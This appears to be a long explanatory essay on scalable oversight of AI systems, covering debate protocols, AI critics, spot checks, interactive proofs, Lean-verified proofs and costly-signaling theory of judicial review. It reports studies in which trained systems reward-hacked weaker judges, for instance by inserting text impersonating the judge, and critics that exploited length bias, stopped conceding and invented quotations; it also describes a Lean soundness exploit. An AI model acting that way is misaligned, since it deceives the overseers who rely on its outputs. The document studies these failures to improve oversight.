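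Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained two small language models to play prover and estimator on reading questions, and the models settled into uninformative or exploitative strategies. This is weak evidence against the method, since the models had only a billion parameters and, before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. Still, a proof about ideal players does not guarantee that training will produce them.

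### Ruling out fragile arguments

Under the protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, a proposer can lose because its argument is fragile, meaning that a few false claims could change the result. Suppose the reviewer would accept a statistical assumption if most of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. The proposer says that 66 papers meet both conditions. If fewer than half of the 99 do, at most 49 qualify, so at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random then has about a one in four chance of hitting a false claim. If the proposer had said that 50 papers qualified, a single false claim could change the result, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it.

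Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. It is about 4 when two-thirds of the papers support the claim and 50 when barely half do.

1. The proposer answers the question, divides it into smaller claims and states which of them are true. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as majority vote, must turn those statements into the proposer's answer.
2. The critic calculates the sensitivity. If it exceeds the agreed limit, the proposer loses.
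3. Otherwise the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation.
4. The proposer divides that claim in turn. After *d* rounds, a person judges the claim that is left.

If the original answer is wrong, each debate catches the proposer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*, where ρ is the sensitivity and *d* is the number of rounds. With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch a wrong answer 95% of the time. The reviewer would judge 190 small claims, whereas a full check of 99 claims at each of three levels would take 970,299 judgments. The critic only has to understand the argument's structure, not know which claims are false, so the proposer gains nothing by hiding the flaw.

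This guarantee is stronger than the one prover-estimator debate offers, because it holds for each question instead of on average and the critic can follow the same strategy whatever the proposer does. But the result assumes the reviewer judges the small claims correctly. If the proposer is honest and the reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of true small claims, the chance of getting through 190 checks without such a mistake is only about 15%. A reviewer who rejected a conclusion after one failed check would therefore reject most correct ones. Asking several people about each disputed claim would help if they made different mistakes.

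Some true conclusions also have only fragile arguments. For example, a bridge is unsafe if one essential bolt has cracked, even if all the others are sound. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking people questions can do substantially better on these problems. A proposer with a true but fragile argument therefore loses unless it can find a sturdier one.

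### What happened when weaker judges heard debates

Early experiments made the judge weaker by hiding information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. With debate, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and model judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer. Julian Michael explains in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the consultant has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, so a judge who always believes it will be right half the time.

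A debater who can quote from a hidden story gives the judge facts as well as arguments. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). When judges could see the same material as the debaters, they did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered the question directly. Those judges are closer to the position of a reviewer who has the whole record but cannot follow it.

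Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what makes the difference, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it agreed or disagreed. Neither was assigned a side to defend. A weaker model, which saw the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly. They also reviewed correct verdicts to see how often the judges had done their own checking.

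| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
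| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judge often summarized the arguments instead of checking them. No pair met only one of these conditions, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters.

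Where debate helped, it cut the rate of false approvals by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of false vetoes about the same. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals rarely changed a verdict.

### People gained more than models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can change a mistaken belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. One topic was supersonic aircraft, which some participants thought had never existed. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements before and after reading an exchange by Claude Opus 4.5 or taking part in one. About half began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with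 a false one.

Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain only brought it up to that level. After the debate, its members were still wrong more than 40% of the time. If they were equally accurate on right and wrong conclusions, and vetoed every conclusion they disbelieved, they would catch 576 of the 1,000 wrong conclusions in the earlier example and reject about 3,800 of the 9,000 right ones.

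A reviewer could avoid many of those refusals by acting only when confident. Carro and colleagues pooled the participants who had read debates. Those who reported at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the group.

Model judges started with much more knowledge and gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debate, a drop just short of statistical significance, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate. When the researchers told models to start with particular true or false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed.

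Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The judge models' training data probably included most of the facts, so the true side had little to add, while the false side could still mislead them. This explanation would also account for the large gains in the hidden-story experiments. However, Carro and colleagues used simple factual questions and did not ask specialists to verify the statements. The results are less informative about a 300-page analysis in which the difficulty lies in the reasoning.

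### Panels of judges

A panel, like those in courts of appeal, might correct individual judges' mistakes in a debate. If three judges are each right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 61% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the panel does no better than one judge.

Voting worked well for people in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident members' votes counted for more. In groups that discussed the question after reading the debate, the discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

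Panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve significantly under any voting rule, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Making three copies reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority switched answers during discussion 25.8% of the time when they were right, but only 17.7% of the time when they were wrong. Panels of seven drawn from different models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given these judges different personas, so the gain may not come from the mixture of models alone. Still, these results give a company little reason to expect that adding copies of one model to a review panel will lead them to catch one another's mistakes.

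### Learning what the judge likes

The debaters in these experiments had not trained against the judges they faced. Training can teach a system which errors a particular judge will accept, and this danger is where AI systems differ most from agencies. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems using a model's own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. By the end, at least 79% of the accepted answers were wrong.

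In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the system learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. About 90% of its answers contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The system's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

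With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the system kept most of what it had learned. The system's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the true answers. The critic improved peak accuracy only slightly, but it also kept accuracy from collapsing afterwards. That matters more because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

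The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time, because the judge favored length. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, though a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. They think debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Instructions to be honest did not prevent this behavior. The researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge sided against the proposer, and late in training it rarely conceded. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution.

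Letting the proposer reply helped this weakened judge, although Elasky and colleagues had found that rebuttals made no difference. The critics in their experiments had not been trained to win, and they more often accepted wrong solutions than invented objections. A reply is more useful when the critic has learned to bluff, much as an agency needs a chance to answer challengers who benefit from delay.

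Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. A critic may therefore be able to recognize a wrong solution and still fail to convince a weaker reviewer, which counts against the hope that lies are always easy to expose.

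### A critic who works for the reviewer

The findings about opening statements suggest an arrangement that takes less work than a full debate. The system proposes a conclusion, a separate AI critiques it once, and the reviewer reads both the conclusion and the critique. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which critiques by AI models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also reported flaws that did not exist.

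Such a critic could have pointed out several errors in the ozone analysis that the EPA administrator was likely to miss, including the failure to separate the effects of ozone from those of hot weather. It might also have found the doubled estimate by recalculating it from the original studies. An AI critic costs much less than a lawsuit, so the administrator could instruct one critic to look for harm to people with asthma and another to look for unnecessary costs to factories. That would reduce the advantage of wealthy objectors but give considerable power to whoever chooses and instructs the critics.

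How far the reviewer must trust the critic depends on the objection. If the critic says that page 40 contradicts page 212, the reviewer can read both pages instead of trusting the critic. If the critic says that the analysis used the wrong statistical model, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether the objection is right.

Suppose a critic examines the conclusions of the system that had learned to remove every visible fault and was still wrong in 700 of 10,000 cases. The critic objects to 420 of the wrong conclusions and to 930 of the 9,300 right ones. A reviewer who refuses whenever the critic objects has in effect handed the critic the veto. This lowers the error rate among approvals from 7% to 3.2%, but 69% of the refusals are mistakes. A reviewer who can check the objections, and who dismisses 80% of the unfounded ones and 10% of the sound ones, approves 42 more wrong conclusions but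 also 744 more right ones. The error rate among approvals is then 3.4%, and the number of right conclusions refused falls from 930 to 186.

The cement case suggests that an administrator who cannot judge an objection can still require the system to answer the critic, as the court required EPA to answer the engineer. The administrator can then look for a smaller disagreement that a person can settle, such as which of two numbers appears in a study.

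A critic's silence is reassuring only if the critic would probably have found and reported an error. A critic built from the same model as the system may miss the same errors, and one that shares the system's aims could keep quiet about an error it found. Choosing a critic from another developer makes both problems less likely, but two models that learned from similar data may still make the same mistake.

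## Small checks that need no expertise

A reviewer can also test a conclusion without a critic's help by choosing small parts of it to check. For example, the reviewer might compare one figure with its source or redo one sum. Such a check requires little understanding of the whole conclusion, but it is useful only if it has a reasonable chance of finding an error.

Checking parts of an argument at random often gives a reviewer a poor chance of finding an error. Suppose an AI system's argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the reviewer checks 50 at random. The reviewer has a 5% chance of finding the false step and would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance. If 100 steps were false, the same 50 checks would find at least one more than 99% of the time. But one false step can be enough to ruin an argument, so the reviewer needs a way to make a single error show up in many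 places.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977 the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds described a test that does this for the multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose a company has 1,000 factories that need the same 1,000 materials in different quantities, and 1,000 suppliers each quote a price for every material. An AI system multiplies the table of quantities by the table of prices to work out what each factory would pay each supplier. The answer has a million entries, and the ordinary method takes 1,000 multiplications for each, so redoing the work that way would take a billion multiplications. If a single entry were wrong, checking 50 at random would find it only 0.005% of the time.

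Freivalds' test needs about a million multiplications:

1. The reviewer flips a coin for each supplier and selects the suppliers whose coins land heads.
2. For each material, the reviewer adds up the selected suppliers' prices. This gives one combined price list.
3. The reviewer uses the combined list to calculate what each factory would pay if it bought a full set of materials from every selected supplier.
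4. The reviewer compares that total with the sum of the selected suppliers' entries for the same factory in the system's table.

If the table is right, the totals always match. If one entry is wrong, they differ whenever the coins select that entry's supplier, which happens half the time. Several wrong entries for one factory might cancel out, but then turning over the coin of one of those suppliers adds or removes its error, and the totals no longer match. So a mistake goes undetected for at most half of the possible combinations of flips. Five tests with fresh flips miss a wrong table at most 1/2⁵, or about 3%, of the time, and 20 tests miss it less than once in a million.

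The reviewer doesn't need to know how the system calculated the table, or even what the numbers mean. But the system must hand over the table before the reviewer flips the coins. Otherwise, it could use the coin results, which determine the selected suppliers, to arrange its errors so that they cancel. Courts have a similar reason for making an agency settle its record before review begins.

Sampling works here because each total combines about half of a factory's entries, so one wrong entry affects half of all possible tests. Polynomials can spread an error further. A list of 1,000 numbers determines a polynomial of degree 999 or less, which a computer can evaluate at a million other points. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 999 points. Changing one number in the list therefore changes at least 999,001 of the million values, so comparing the two versions at one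 of those points at random reveals the change about 99.9% of the time.

### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists have used this idea to build interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weak verifier. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover should be able to convince it of a false one, except with a small probability. These requirements limit false vetoes and false approvals. By 1992 researchers had shown that a single prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same large class that the original debate theorem covers, without a second prover to point out lies.

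Researchers still turned to debate because many tasks depend on human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the classical results apply only to computations that someone can describe mathematically. A protocol can turn a calculation into polynomials and check them at a random point. That method fails for human judgment because a lawyer can say whether one clause of a contract is fair but has no answer for a point between two clauses. Other researchers have proved that no efficient interactive proof works for every computation that relies on outside answers like the lawyer's.

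Chen and colleagues showed that efficient proofs are possible if the result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small fraction of the outside answers were wrong. Suppose an AI system sorts 700,000 public comments and reports that most oppose a new rule, when only 30% do. It must have mislabelled at least 140,000 comments, or 20% of the total, so a reviewer who reads 14 at random will find a wrong label about 96% of the time. But if the system reports that no comment raises an objection the agency has failed to answer, a single comment could make that false, as the majority thought one had in the smog case. The reviewer might then have to read all 700,000.

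Chen and colleagues argue that a result built on human judgments should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes. Designers can sometimes achieve this by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, but this doesn't work when the result depends on a single fact, like the cracked bolt in the bridge.

Spot checks also require the system to commit to its answers in advance. A reviewer can save a file of 700,000 labels, but a long computation may produce more intermediate answers than the reviewer can store. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works when the verifier controls the computer running the AI system. The verifier saves the system's state, asks one question, restores the saved state and asks the next. Unlike a human witness under cross-examination, the system cannot adjust its second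 answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first question.

Guan and colleagues tested how much checking this method requires on a simple task. A small program looked at six pixels of a picture and guessed which handwritten digit it showed. A larger computation collected up to 67 million such guesses about the same picture and reported whether most of them were for a particular digit. The verifier needed to check only about 76 guesses, and the chance of accepting a false report was less than one in a trillion. So few were enough because about 30% of the guesses would have had to change to alter the majority result.

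The verifier confirmed what most of the guesses were, not which digit the picture showed, and a single guess was right only about 59% of the time. The method could not correct a mistake that most of the guesses shared, and the same would be true if people had made them. Its guarantee also no longer holds if the system can store notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind, as an AI agent with access to outside files might.

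### When the person checking makes mistakes

In these proofs the verifier carries out every check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces that verifier with a person who gets tired and makes mistakes. The person reviews one fixed claim over several rounds. In each round the person chooses a check, the AI system supplies the details, and the person carries it out. If a check fails, the person refuses the claim and the review ends. Each passed check adds evidence, and more if the check was more likely to expose a false claim. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance, and refuses it if the rounds run out first.

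The designers of a review set two limits on error. The first is on the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the system replies, and the second is on the chance of refusing a true claim from an honest system. Extra checks help meet the first limit but make the second harder to meet, because the reviewer can mistakenly refuse a true claim at each one.

Let *d* be the chance that a correctly performed check exposes a false claim, and *h* the chance that the person performs a check correctly. In the worst case, every mistake leads the person to accept a false claim or reject a true one. A false claim then survives *n* checks with probability at most (1 − *hd*)^*n*, while a true claim survives with probability at least *h*^*n*, provided the system always supplies the details the person needs. The table shows what happens if the person makes a mistake in 1% of checks.

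| Chance that a check exposes a false claim | Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Freivalds' test) | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
| 5% | 59 | 5% | 55% |
| 1% | 302 | 5% | 5% |

Even a careful reviewer must therefore repeat a weak check many times. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organizer checking a ten-session conference schedule for speaker and room conflicts. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organizer checks one at random each time. An organizer who gets 90% of checks right would need 332 random checks to limit false approvals to 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would take less than a third of the work.

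A reviewer could prevent many mistaken rejections by repeating any failed check before rejecting the claim. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, a true claim then fails a given check once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, and passes all 59 checks more than 99% of the time.

Fatigue also limits reviews, because a person with a fixed amount of attention can give less to each check as the number of checks grows. Zhang and colleagues worked through a version of Freivalds' test with targets of 5% for false approvals and 10% for false vetoes. Only a review of exactly five checks was sure to meet both. Four checks could let through too many false claims, and six or more could reject too many true ones. Multiplying the matrices directly would also miss a target, because the person would be more likely to make a mistake in that larger task. But when the researchers halved their estimate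 of its mental burden, direct multiplication met both targets. They assumed these burdens rather than measuring them, and nobody has yet tested the protocol on people.

Zhang and colleagues let reviewers ask about anything that looks odd, but these questions don't count toward acceptance unless someone can show how likely they are to expose an error. Otherwise, the system could use its answers to steer the reviewer toward sound parts. In their design, random checks continue alongside the reviewer's questions and supply the guaranteed evidence.

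The researchers also ran simulations in which one AI model, the prover, defended an answer and a weaker model, the verifier, questioned it. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and the harder Humanity's Last Exam. In the table, a first answer counts as refused if the verifier rejected it or the prover changed it during the exchange.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Wrong first answers refused | Right first answers refused |
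|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 96% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | GPQA | 63% (5 of 8) | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 63% | 27% |

Haiku reviewed answers well on the easier questions. On the harder ones it rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, so its review was no better than chance. It may have lacked the knowledge to question the parts that mattered. In a separate test on GPQA, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, and Haiku accepted it 6% of the time. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted the wrong answer 9% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

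These simulations suggest that when the material is too hard for the reviewer, conversation alone is an unreliable substitute for checks with a known chance of exposing an error. They do not test the mathematical guarantees, because the verifiers could ask whatever they liked instead of running such checks.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics offers the strongest form of checking without understanding. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write a proof in a language precise enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step. For example, given that every multiple of 4 is even and that *n* is a multiple of 4, the kernel will accept that *n* is even. Applying fixed rules like this one requires no understanding of the overall argument. Because the kernel checks every step instead of a sample, it rejects a proof that contains even one false step.

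In August 2026 a team of Claude agents used Lean to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had announced a proof in 1993. Anthropic recounts that specialists had been checking it for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap, and that Wiles needed a year to repair it. The agents followed a simplified version of his repaired argument. They finished in 11 days and wrote about 13 million lines, which would take a person five months to read at one line per second without stopping.

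Nobody has to read the proof to know that the theorem is true. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the team rebuilt the whole proof and confirmed that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms and left no step unproved. A separate tool ran the proof through Lean's kernel again and compared the theorem with a reference version. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers in a different language, also accepted every part.

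A less careful reviewer might have stopped at Lean's check marks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a proof a few lines long that also received them. The security company had found a bug in how Lean handled text. If someone asked for one character from an impossibly distant position, Lean's logical rules gave an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole original. The company used this disagreement to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

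The bogus proof worked by having Lean trust the result of running compiled code, which Lean listed as a fourth axiom beside the usual three. The kernel was not at fault. A reviewer who knew no number theory could have caught the problem by printing the list of axioms and comparing it with the standard one. Lean's developers fixed the mistake within five days. Kernels can have bugs too, so a second, independent kernel is worth having. A bug in Lean's kernel once let through an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers.

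### Proving the wrong statement

A kernel can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person must still confirm that the statement means what everyone thinks it means. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem because people wrote the one-line statement before the agents began, and it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The reviewer can ignore the roughly 29,500 intermediate theorems because the kernel would reject any step that relied on a theorem too weak to support it.

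Other statements are harder to read. Suppose a bank asks an AI system to prove that its software never lets customers withdraw more than their balance. The system supplies a valid proof, but the proof's formal definition of "balance" includes deposits that have not yet cleared. A customer could deposit a bad check and withdraw the money the same day without contradicting the theorem. The reviewer can find this problem without following the proof, but only by reading every definition the statement depends on.

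In one project on prime numbers, an AI tool proved a lemma, or intermediate result, whose formal statement was wrong, and Lean accepted the proof. A participant wrote on Lean Zulip, a forum for Lean users, that a person might have noticed that the lemma was suspiciously easy to prove. The participant also thought someone would have found the mistake when trying to use the lemma elsewhere in the project. A mistake in the statement of a final theorem would not be caught that way, because nothing later in the proof depends on the theorem.

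It is therefore safer for someone other than the system to write the statement before the proof begins. A discussion on Lean Zulip (2025) describes a paper for which ChatGPT wrote nearly all of a formal proof thousands of lines long. Its human authors did not worry that they had proved the wrong theorem, because researchers at Google DeepMind had already published the formal statement. The mathematician Johan Commelin had proposed the same division of labor on Lean Zulip (2024), writing that even if AI does the proofs, "we still want to do the statement by hand".

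Commelin was discussing the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that takes serious work even to state. It lists every basic building block of a large class of mathematical objects, and a reader needs a definition of each one. Another participant, Mario Carneiro, recalled suggestions to define some of them as the simple group with a certain enormous number of elements. He called such definitions technically true but unhelpful. A non-specialist could not tell from them whether the theorem described the right objects.

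A reviewer may also learn from a certified proof that a theorem is true without learning why. Claude described its Fermat proof as "not readable as mathematics", and Anthropic does not think that formal proofs should replace explanations written for people. This matters little to a reviewer who only has to accept or reject the theorem, but it matters more to someone who has to decide what to do next, such as a bank that wants to change its software without losing the guarantee.

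### Claims about the world

Most conclusions that a company or government has to review can't be proved the way a theorem can. A reviewer can confirm that an ozone analysis adds up its predicted deaths correctly, but no calculation can show that the studies behind it measured ozone's effect properly. Zhang and colleagues note that comparing a claim with its source does not show whether the source is right. Events will eventually show whether a forecast was right, but usually after the reviewer has had to decide. No procedure can check a judgment about how many deaths justify closing a factory.

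Formal methods can still help with part of the work. A system could prove in Lean that, under certain assumptions about ozone, a limit of 60 parts per billion would prevent 2,000 deaths a year. A system asked to list its assumptions might omit an important one, but Lean's kernel would reject a proof that left out an assumption it needed. The reviewer would therefore have a complete list, though someone with expertise would still have to judge whether the assumptions are true.

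A reviewer can do a rougher version of the same check on ordinary calculations. If the system delivers its ozone analysis as a program, the reviewer can rerun it after changing each input by 10% and see which inputs change the result most. In the earlier example, where the system doubled the true effect of ozone on deaths, that number would turn out to be one of the most important inputs, and the reviewer could compare it with the study it came from. That comparison would reveal a copying mistake but not a mistake in the study itself.

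*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems may differ most from the people who review them on claims about the world. Research on scalable oversight usually treats an AI system as if it were the reviewer with far more computing power. Lechner and colleagues point out that even a superhuman system runs on a physical computer, and computer scientists generally believe that no such machine can efficiently solve the hardest cases of many problems. When a system appears to do so, it has probably learned patterns in the cases that nature produces. One example they cite is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

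A system trained on millions of medical records might correctly predict that a drug is dangerous for people with a rare combination of conditions. It may have no chain of reasoning for a doctor to check, because the evidence is a pattern spread across all the records. The doctor could test the prediction on new patients, but that takes time and may harm them. An interactive proof could show that the system calculated its prediction correctly from the records, but not that the records were accurate or that future patients would resemble past ones.

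Superior reasoning can still matter, because a system can reason much better than people without solving the hardest cases of every problem. Agents proved Fermat's theorem in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take years. But a proof checker was available, so the reviewer's disadvantage in reasoning hardly mattered. No proof checker can remove the disadvantage a reviewer has when a conclusion depends on facts that people have not learned.

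Lechner and colleagues also studied systems that learn only from a reviewer's verdicts and never see the right answers. They proved that a few wrong verdicts can cause a disproportionate number of additional mistakes. In some cases, a system makes at most 10 mistakes if every verdict is right, but 10 wrong verdicts can raise the total to something on the order of 100. When a system learns from labelled examples instead, the number of extra mistakes can stay much closer to the number of wrong labels. The researchers constructed these cases to show how bad the problem can get, so the cases aren't evidence of how often it occurs in practice. They do show that a reviewer who is nearly always right may still not be good enough to train a system.

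Courts have had almost none of these tools. Judges do make local checks, as when Justice White compared what NHTSA wrote about continuous seatbelts in 1978 and 1981. But they usually check the points a challenger disputes rather than points chosen at random, so they can't say how likely they were to find an error elsewhere. They can't restore an official's memory to an earlier state, and no agency publishes its reasoning in a form where a single mistake would show up wherever a judge looked. Better mathematics would have been of limited help, since no test of NHTSA's arithmetic could have shown whether drivers would unhook their automatic belts.

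## What effort tells a reviewer who cannot follow the argument

A judge who cannot follow an expert's argument or test parts of it may still see how much work went into it. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, argues that the judge can learn something about the conclusion from that effort alone, because an agency has little reason to spend years defending a rule it knows will do little good.

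Stephenson, a Harvard law professor, argued that the time and money an agency spends on an explanation make it informative, even to a judge who understands none of it. He was answering critics of hard look review, who said that judges could not understand the technical explanations they demanded, that agency staff could write a plausible one for almost any decision, and that writing it used up time and money. He accepted all three criticisms for the sake of argument.

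### How an expensive explanation separates good rules from bad ones

Suppose a rule is worth 10 to an agency when it is also good from the court's point of view, and 2 when it is not. The agency knows which kind of rule it has, but the court doesn't. If the court requires an explanation that takes 5 units of effort, measured on the same scale, the agency will explain a good rule for a net gain of 5 and drop a bad one, because explaining it would mean a net loss of 3. The court can then approve every explained rule without reading the explanation. If an explanation takes only 0.1 units of effort, the agency gains by explaining both kinds of rule, and the court learns nothing from receiving an explanation. If it takes more than 10, the agency will drop good rules too.

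The court must be able to tell roughly how much effort went into the explanation. Stephenson thinks a judge can distinguish thousands of hours of skilled work from something that interns put together in a couple of days. The rules the agency values most must also tend to be better ones for the court. If an industry had captured the agency, the agency might value bad rules at 10 and good ones at 2. It would then put great effort into explaining only the bad rules, and the court would have reason to be suspicious of a rule with an elaborate explanation.

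Stephenson's own examples involve the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards. Suppose a new limit on a pollutant could save any number of lives a year from 0 to 20, all equally likely. OSHA knows the number and thinks the limit is worthwhile if it saves at least 12. The court would want at least 18. If OSHA issues the rule, the court can infer that the number is between 12 and 20. Its best estimate is 16, so it should reject the rule. But suppose OSHA also compiles a record, which takes so much effort that OSHA would do it only if the rule saved at least 4 lives more than its usual minimum of 12. The number must then be at least 16, so the court's estimate rises to 18 and it can approve the rule.

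This requirement stops rules that would save between 12 and 16 lives, which make up two-thirds of the rules that OSHA would otherwise issue but a fully informed court would refuse. It stops no rules that such a court would accept. Still, half of the rules the court approves would save fewer than 18 lives.

The signal becomes weaker when the agency also cares about something the court considers irrelevant. In another of Stephenson's examples, a rule saves between 0 and 20 lives and also brings OSHA political benefits that it values at between 0 and 20 lives. OSHA will act if the total is at least 10, while the court wants 15 lives saved. He calculates that the court would be satisfied by a record that takes effort OSHA values at 10 lives. That effort raises OSHA's threshold to 20, and he treats every total from 20 to 40 as equally likely, although few combinations produce a total near 40.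 The correct estimate of lives saved is about 13, and OSHA would have to put in effort it values at 15 lives to meet the court's standard. His general point still holds, but mixed motives mean the signal requires more effort than he thought.

Judges do not say they review agencies this way, but Stephenson replies that they may do so by intuition, and points to opinions that mention the size of a record with approval. In one of them, *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court called the "sheer volume of proceedings" on nuclear waste impressive. That volume was reasonable evidence that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cared about its rule, but much weaker evidence that anyone would build the repository the rule relied on, since an agency can care intensely about a conclusion that is wrong.

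### When polished writing costs almost nothing

Stephenson recognized that a record that took almost no effort to produce could not work as a signal. He also predicted that an agency that became better at writing records would have to produce more impressive ones, because courts would learn that a given record represented less effort. Suppose a 200-page explanation that used to take 5 units of effort now takes 0.1 because an AI system writes it. To require the same effort as before, the court would have to demand 10,000 pages, and it would have to demand more each time writing became easier.

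In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied a similar change on Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. They measured how closely proposals for coding jobs were tailored to the job description. Before language models were widely available, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who put more effort into their proposals were more likely to complete the job. After language models became widely available, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

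Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the April 2023 introduction of an AI tool for writing application letters, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and marketing jobs. The correlation between tailoring a letter and the employer's decision to contact the worker fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, because employers could not tell which those were, so workers who still wrote their own letters lost part of the benefit of doing so. Experienced employers reacted more strongly than newcomers.

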